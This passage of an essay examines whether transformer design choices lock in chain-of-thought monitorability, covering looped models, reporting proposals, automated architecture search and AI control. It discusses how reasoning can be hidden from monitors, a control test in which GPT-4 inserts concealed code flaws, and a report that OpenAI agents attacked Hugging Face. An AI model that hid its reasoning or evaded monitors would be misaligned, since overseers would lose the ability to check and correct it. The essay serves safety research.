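| 40 loops | 1,640 | 6 |
| 249 loops | 10,000 | 0 |

Real models write far more than the minimum, and no model uses every layer perfectly. But the table shows why both sides could be right. At twice GPT-4's depth, a model still has to put a long plan into words many times. At 100 times the depth, it no longer needs to write, and a monitor would depend entirely on the model's tendency to do so anyway.

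An ordinary transformer would need thousands of separate layers to be equally deep, and training them would be extremely expensive. A developer can deepen a looped model by changing only the number of loops. Huginn worked at 64 loops although its training had seldom used so many. A company could therefore train a model at a modest depth and increase the depth later under competitive pressure, perhaps with a little more training.

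Nobody has shown that hundreds of loops would be useful in a leading model, though. Huginn has the most loops of the published models but is weak at reasoning. Ouro works with four loops and Loopie with two. Every extra loop also takes time and compute, and at some point more loops probably stop improving the answer. If that point comes early in large models too, competition will not push developers towards very deep looping.

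Astra's looping seems to be a small increase in depth, and the fear that it sets a precedent is reasonable but unproven. The size of the drop in monitorability is harder to explain. GPT-4 could do far less than Astra without writing out its reasoning, and doubling its depth alone would probably not close that gap. Either looping helps more than the change in depth suggests, or something else was also making models less dependent on written reasoning.

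### Causes other than architecture

Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and gave three causes, none of which was looping. First, reasoning models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to train much of that communication directly, which makes it harder to avoid training the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

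Later research by the same company supports the last cause but does not clear architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that both better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

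where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better one would have a lower figure. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can affect the other warning sign, by giving a model more control over its chain of thought.

Pachocki is a co-author of that study, and its results are compatible with his September statement. Monitorability could decline even if the architecture stayed the same, and looping could speed up the decline. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a collection of published results. Better perplexity goes with a greater ability to work without writing out the steps, and changes such as looping can increase that ability.

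OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It makes no such claim about the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, and it does not say how much of that jump came from looping and how much from better pretraining. It also reports that the two abilities rose together. A fair test would be to train a looped model and an ordinary one with the same data and compute, then compare how much each could do without writing out its reasoning.

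Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative, even if its design stays the same. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought directly, even just to make it shorter, might make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. OpenAI is fairly confident that training put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning.

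The decline extends beyond Astra. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee and that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Architecture is therefore one of several causes, and probably not the main one so far. Banning loops would not remove the effects of better pretraining. But looping could matter much more if developers found a way to use it at great depth, because it raises the number of steps a model can take, while better pretraining improves what the model can do within a fixed number of steps.

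### A useful limit that developers can remove

Readable reasoning passes the test of contingency fairly well. According to Geiping and colleagues, researchers have rediscovered looping in every decade of machine learning. If looped models had suited the chips and training methods of the late 2010s, the first reasoning models might have done most of their thinking internally. But training on human text pushes any model somewhat towards using words, and developers had strong commercial reasons to train on such text whatever the architecture.

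Readable reasoning is a much weaker example of entrenchment. Researchers have built monitors, tests and safety policies around the chain of thought, but OpenAI has reportedly added loops anyway. The company can still sell a model that is harder to monitor, and looping saves computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less of it.

Some of the loss may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It does not involve a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less monitorable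 through other training, and monitorability improved in all three. The method might restore a model's tendency to write out its reasoning, but it could not restore the need to do so in a model deep enough to reason without writing.

The ordinary transformer's fixed depth rules out long internal reasoning. Developers see this as a drawback, while safety researchers value it as a protection. The safety method that relies on it is at risk because the transformer design did not freeze as firmly as the genetic code did.

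A later choice could still become entrenched. If companies spent years fitting their chips, software and training data to very deep looped models, they would lose much of that work by going back to shallow ones. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) similarly says that a company can stop developing a hard-to-monitor architecture more cheaply early in research.

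### Proposals to keep reasoning readable

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that companies report the "opaque serial depth" of their models, meaning the longest chain of steps that can take place without appearing in readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally.

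Companies keep their architectures secret, so Redwood Research suggests that they state the depth as a multiple of some public model's depth, much as Pachocki did with GPT-4. An outside evaluator could check the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. Employees would also have a way to report false statements. Companies would also let outside experts examine their evidence on monitorability, and would publish a policy on how they weigh monitorability against performance.

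A limit on depth alone would miss the gains from better pretraining, since two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they can do without a chain of thought. Redwood Research therefore also proposes comparing a model's ability without a chain of thought to its overall ability. If a new method raised ability without a chain of thought much faster than expected from past progress, it would deserve closer study. draganover asks all the leading laboratories to publish how this ability changes with perplexity in their models, as OpenAI has done.

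Reporting alone would not stop a company from using a deeper design. Kokotajlo's standard would have to include technical specifications precise enough for companies to follow. Pachocki also wants shared safety requirements for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Any such rule would need to cover competitors, because a company that kept its models shallow on its own could lose customers to one that didn't.

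Korbak and colleagues also argue against making the rules too rigid. Some training that acts on the chain of thought might make models behave much better, and an unconditional promise to avoid such training would prevent that improvement. They would let a company accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment, provided it had measured both.

In the system card, OpenAI says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. These could include a different kind of monitoring, such as reading the model's internal states. The card does not give a figure for the limit.

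## How far deliberate redesign breaks the comparison

The most obvious objection to comparing AI architectures with frozen accidents is that evolution can't plan ahead, whereas a company can decide to limit the depth of its next model. Biologists, historians and philosophers have long argued about how far technology evolves as organisms do. Their work suggests that deliberate redesign makes lock-in weaker in most ways but stronger in a few.

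### Intermediate designs and foresight

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined designers who had to turn a propeller engine into a jet engine one bolt at a time, keeping every version able to fly. Real engineers don't need a half-finished engine to fly, and AI developers don't need a half-converted model to work, because nobody is using it yet. On this point, the case for lock-in is much weaker in AI than in biology.

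Companies still face a version of the problem, because they have to keep releasing products that sell. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), Arthur notes that a new technology often starts out worse than a mature one, which engineers have spent years extending to get around its limits. If a new architecture needed three years of work to catch up with the transformer, few companies could afford to develop it. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers did not need such a long catch-up period, which may be partly why developers adopted them so quickly.

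The biologist François Jacob, in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), compared natural selection to a tinkerer who uses whatever is lying around. An engineer has a plan and obtains materials and tools to suit it, as the researchers who built Syn57 did. Such planning weakens lock-in, but it requires people to know what they are aiming for. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge has to try things blindly and keep what works. Much research on AI architectures works this way, because nobody can reliably predict a design's performance from its description.

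Foresight can also strengthen lock-in. A developer may keep using the transformer because it expects chip makers and rivals to do the same. Evolution has no counterpart to this, since mutation and selection do not involve expectations.

### Borrowing, starting again and dependent parts

In 1948 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber drew two trees, one for life and one for culture. Branches only divide in the tree of life, but they can also rejoin in the tree of culture. His tree of life is too simple, because bacteria exchange genes. AI architectures resemble the tree of culture. Recurrent networks and transformers were rival designs in 2017, and many leading open models now combine them.

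Borrowing weakens lock-in for individual parts, because a developer can take a good part from a rival design without adopting the rest. But it may strengthen lock-in for whatever the designs have in common, such as a stack of layers. A design without that stack can borrow little from the others, just as an early organism with an unusual genetic code could borrow few genes from other organisms.

Developers can also start again by pretraining a model from random weights. But new inventions usually keep more of the old than they need to. In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla gives the example of an electric motor that Joseph Henry built in 1831. It had a bar that rocked up and down like the beam of a steam engine, although electricity did not require it. Similarly, a new pretraining run usually keeps much of the old data, software and training recipe, and the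 same people often work on it.

The two cases also differ in what depends on the design. The proteins that rely on a cell's genetic code survive or fail together. Chips, software libraries, safety tools and researchers' skills that rely on an AI architecture belong to many people, who may not want to change at the same time. This strengthens the case for lock-in. Customers usually strengthen it much less, because they send text to a model and get text back, so a company can replace the model's attention layers without asking them to change anything. This fits Herbert Simon's argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to consist of parts that affect one another only weakly, so one part can change without disturbing the rest.

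### Using AI to search for new designs

If developers can discard any design, an early choice limits them only until they find a better one and have the resources to switch. AI could help with both. It can propose and test far more designs than a human team could, and it can write the software that a new architecture needs, which used to take people years. If it does both well enough, lock-in might last only as long as it takes to train the next model.

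Automated architecture search is older than today's language models, but the earlier systems mostly chose among options that people had listed in advance. In newer systems, language models write the designs themselves as code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe one called ASI-Arch, which works in a loop:

1. A language model reads about earlier experiments, proposes a change to an existing design and writes the code.
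2. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat old ideas or contain errors.
3. The system trains a small version, with 20 million weights, on 1 billion tokens.
4. Another language model analyses the result and stores what it has learned for later rounds.

The search started from DeltaNet, a recurrent design related to the one in Olmo Hybrid. It tested 1,773 designs, and 1,350 did better than DeltaNet. The team tried about 150 of these at 340 million weights, then trained the best five at 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The best of the five averaged 52.0 on 14 tests, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba-2.

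A gain of one point is small, and the five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used between 1.4 and 2 times as much memory. The gain may also be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below the original in the same comparison, mostly because of a single test.

The new designs also closely resembled existing ones. The team had given the system a library of ideas from about 100 human papers on linear attention. A language model classified the source of each idea in the designs, attributing 51.7% to the library, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. Among the best 105 designs, the original share was lower, at 6.6%. These designs mostly rearranged familiar parts, such as gates that control how much information passes through. The classification is rough, but it suggests that the search mostly refined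 what people already knew.

Two of the system's rules would also have made it miss some of the most interesting designs. It stopped any run that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, so it would have rejected a design that suited only some other kind of chip. It also discarded any design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. This was a sensible precaution, because such a large improvement probably meant that the model had access to later tokens, but it would also have excluded a real breakthrough.

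Xu and colleagues also turned what the system had learned from DeltaNet into general rules and tested them on three other recurrent designs. The selected variant of GLA improved by 2.05 points, while those of Mamba-2 and HGRN2 improved by 0.35 and 0.14. The rules helped most with GLA, the design most like DeltaNet, although the team suggests that the other two also had less room to improve.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a similar system, Genesys, which tests designs with 14 million to 350 million weights. It uses genetic programming, a method modelled on evolution that builds new programs by changing and recombining parts of old ones. This raised the share of attempts that produced a valid design by about 86 percentage points compared with asking a language model for one directly, so direct requests can have succeeded at most about 14%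 of the time. Step-by-step change remains useful even when a designer is free to make large jumps, because most large jumps fail.

A newer system, *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), starts without an existing design or a list of permitted parts, which removes a restriction people had imposed on earlier searches. But the language model that writes its first design has learned from decades of human papers and code, so that design is unlikely to be independent of earlier ones.

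These experiments show that AI can search for designs similar to existing ones with few resources, which weakens the case for lock-in among those designs. They are much weaker evidence about designs that differ greatly from existing ones, and a design that works at the model sizes ASI-Arch tested may not work in a leading model.

### What faster AI research changes

AI now helps with most parts of AI research, so its effect on the overall pace may matter more than any one search system. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

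*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3.

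New ideas also need computing power to test them, and this limits how much faster researchers can make progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI multiplies labour by ten and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If both grow tenfold, progress also becomes ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more computing power for them. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

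Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a similar model and estimates how much more productive researchers must have become. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so for overall progress to double, algorithms and architectures have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, this takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of that speed-up. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that researchers can test ten times as many unfamiliar architectures, since those may need large, expensive trials to show whether they work.

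By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The following month, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI's help was offsetting the growing difficulty of research. An interview is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may really differ, or they may have measured different things.

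Whether faster research would break lock-in depends on which projects the extra labour goes to. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models improved, but a company can improve its models by refining one design or by replacing it. In Arthur's model, effort spent on the leading technology increases its lead, so AI that mostly refines transformers could make them harder to replace.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. But researchers rarely handed over high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. For now, the agents probably speed up work in directions that people have already chosen.

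### Why developers might not switch

Even if AI made redesign cheap, companies might not use a safer design. The company that decides whether to switch would pay for the change and might lose customers to faster rivals, while much of the benefit would go to other people.

Suppose two developers can each use a faster design or a safer one. Each earns 10 if both make the same choice. If they choose differently, the one with the faster design takes 4 from the other. Each faster design in use also costs both developers 3 in expected harm, such as the damage from an accident or a loss of public trust. With these invented numbers, one developer's payoffs are:

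| Developer's choice | Rival uses the safer design | Rival uses the faster design |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | 10 | 3 |
| Faster design | 11 | 4 |

The developer does better with the faster design whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both choose the faster design and get 4, although both would have got 10 with the safer one. The table does not include the harm to everyone else.

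This is a harder problem than Sweden's switch to driving on the right, after which no driver had a reason to go back. In the table, a developer gains by returning to the faster design as soon as its rival has given it up, so an agreement needs enforcement as well as a starting date. A charge of 2 for using the faster design would be enough to make the safer one the better choice in both columns, but someone outside the developer would have to be able to check which design it was using.

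The race would work the same way without a frozen accident, because the numbers in the table would be the same if both designs were new and nobody had invested in either. Astra is a better example of such a race than of lock-in, since OpenAI reportedly changed the architecture in a way that can make reasoning harder to monitor. If companies knew that a safer design was worth its total cost but failed to adopt it, the result might count as third-degree path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis would first ask how much it would cost to reach and enforce an agreement.

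Long-lived equipment is closer to ordinary lock-in, since a data centre can operate for decades. But developers can still choose among many architectures, because existing chips can run hybrids, looped transformers and text-diffusion models. Equipment would be a serious obstacle to a safer design only if that design needed a very different kind of calculation.

Companies sometimes accept delays for safety. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, but also thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for defence. That would be a reason to use whichever design is ready first. A temporary pause is also a smaller sacrifice for a company than permanently using a slower design.

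Tadepalli thinks the importance of computing power strengthens the case for limiting how much of it companies can use for research. Such a limit would slow the race without requiring regulators to judge architectures. It would also slow work on safer designs, unless the rules exempted that work.

### Working on the systems we have

Safety researchers have to decide what to work on before they know which architectures will last. In a 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI alignment*, Paul Christiano argued for working on existing methods. By "prosaic" AI he meant very capable systems built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He argued that if such systems were possible, they might arrive soon, and that researchers already knew enough about them to start. He also thought much of the work might remain useful if a new approach replaced them.

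This position depends only on future systems being similar enough to present ones. They could be similar because developers are locked in to the current designs or because those designs are good. The position would be a poor choice if a very different design took over quickly and the old safety methods didn't work on it.

Of the three positions, this one has produced the most widely used methods. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person pick the better-looking clip from each of about 900 pairs of short clips. Developers later used the same basic method, preference training, on language models, and they can repeat it on most architectures. But preference training also made language models much more useful as products, which brought more investment into existing designs. Safety work on current systems can therefore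 strengthen lock-in.

### Building another kind of system

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, objects to the industry's focus on agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. It proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would be designed to understand the world without having goals in it. One of its two main parts would develop theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers were.

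Scientist AI would change the training objective more than the type of network. Both of its parts could be neural networks, perhaps transformers. So the entrenched choice Bengio most wants to reverse is the industry's commitment to agents, and he assumes people can still change it.

One proposed use of Scientist AI, as a guardrail for someone else's agent, does not require the industry to switch. It would estimate how likely each of the agent's proposed actions is to cause harm and block the most dangerous ones. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report a full-scale system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

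David Dalrymple, Bengio and others set out a related proposal, guaranteed safe AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof of safety, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. For a system that directs aircraft, the model would describe how planes move, the safety statement might set a minimum distance between them, and the verifier would check that the system's instructions always kept them at least that far apart.

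In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did something like this for very small networks. They proved several properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with about 13,000 weights, roughly a two-hundred-millionth of the number in Kimi K3. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later committed £59 million to a programme on the wider idea. A verifier could also check a system's proposed plan or program instead of its network, and the network's size and architecture would then matter much less. The proof would still be only as good as the model of the world it relied on, and nobody has such a model for most of what AI agents do.

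Both proposals assume that developers, governments or customers will pay for safer systems even if those systems are slower or less capable. If the payoffs in the table are realistic, getting them to do so would probably take regulation or public money as well as good research.

### Methods that assume little about architecture

Researchers can also develop safety methods that would work on almost any design. Redwood Research's work on AI control is a leading example. It aims to prevent a model from causing harm even if the model is trying to. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 solve programming problems while sometimes trying to hide a deliberate flaw in the code. GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted more, scored each program for how suspicious it looked. People then checked some of the most suspicious programs, or GPT-3.5 rewrote them.

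None of this required access to GPT-4's internal states, so the same test would work on a recurrent, looped or diffusion model. Control therefore hardly depends on whether early design choices are locked in. Companies have begun to use the approach, and *Gemini 4 Argon* lists AI control, including monitoring and prevention, among Google DeepMind's safeguards.

A monitor that ignores a model's internal states also loses any evidence they contain. A weaker model used as a monitor may fail to recognise a harmful action by a much stronger one, and some actions look harmless until later steps reveal their purpose. Monitors can reduce this problem by also reading the chain of thought, but they then depend on a feature that architecture and training can weaken.
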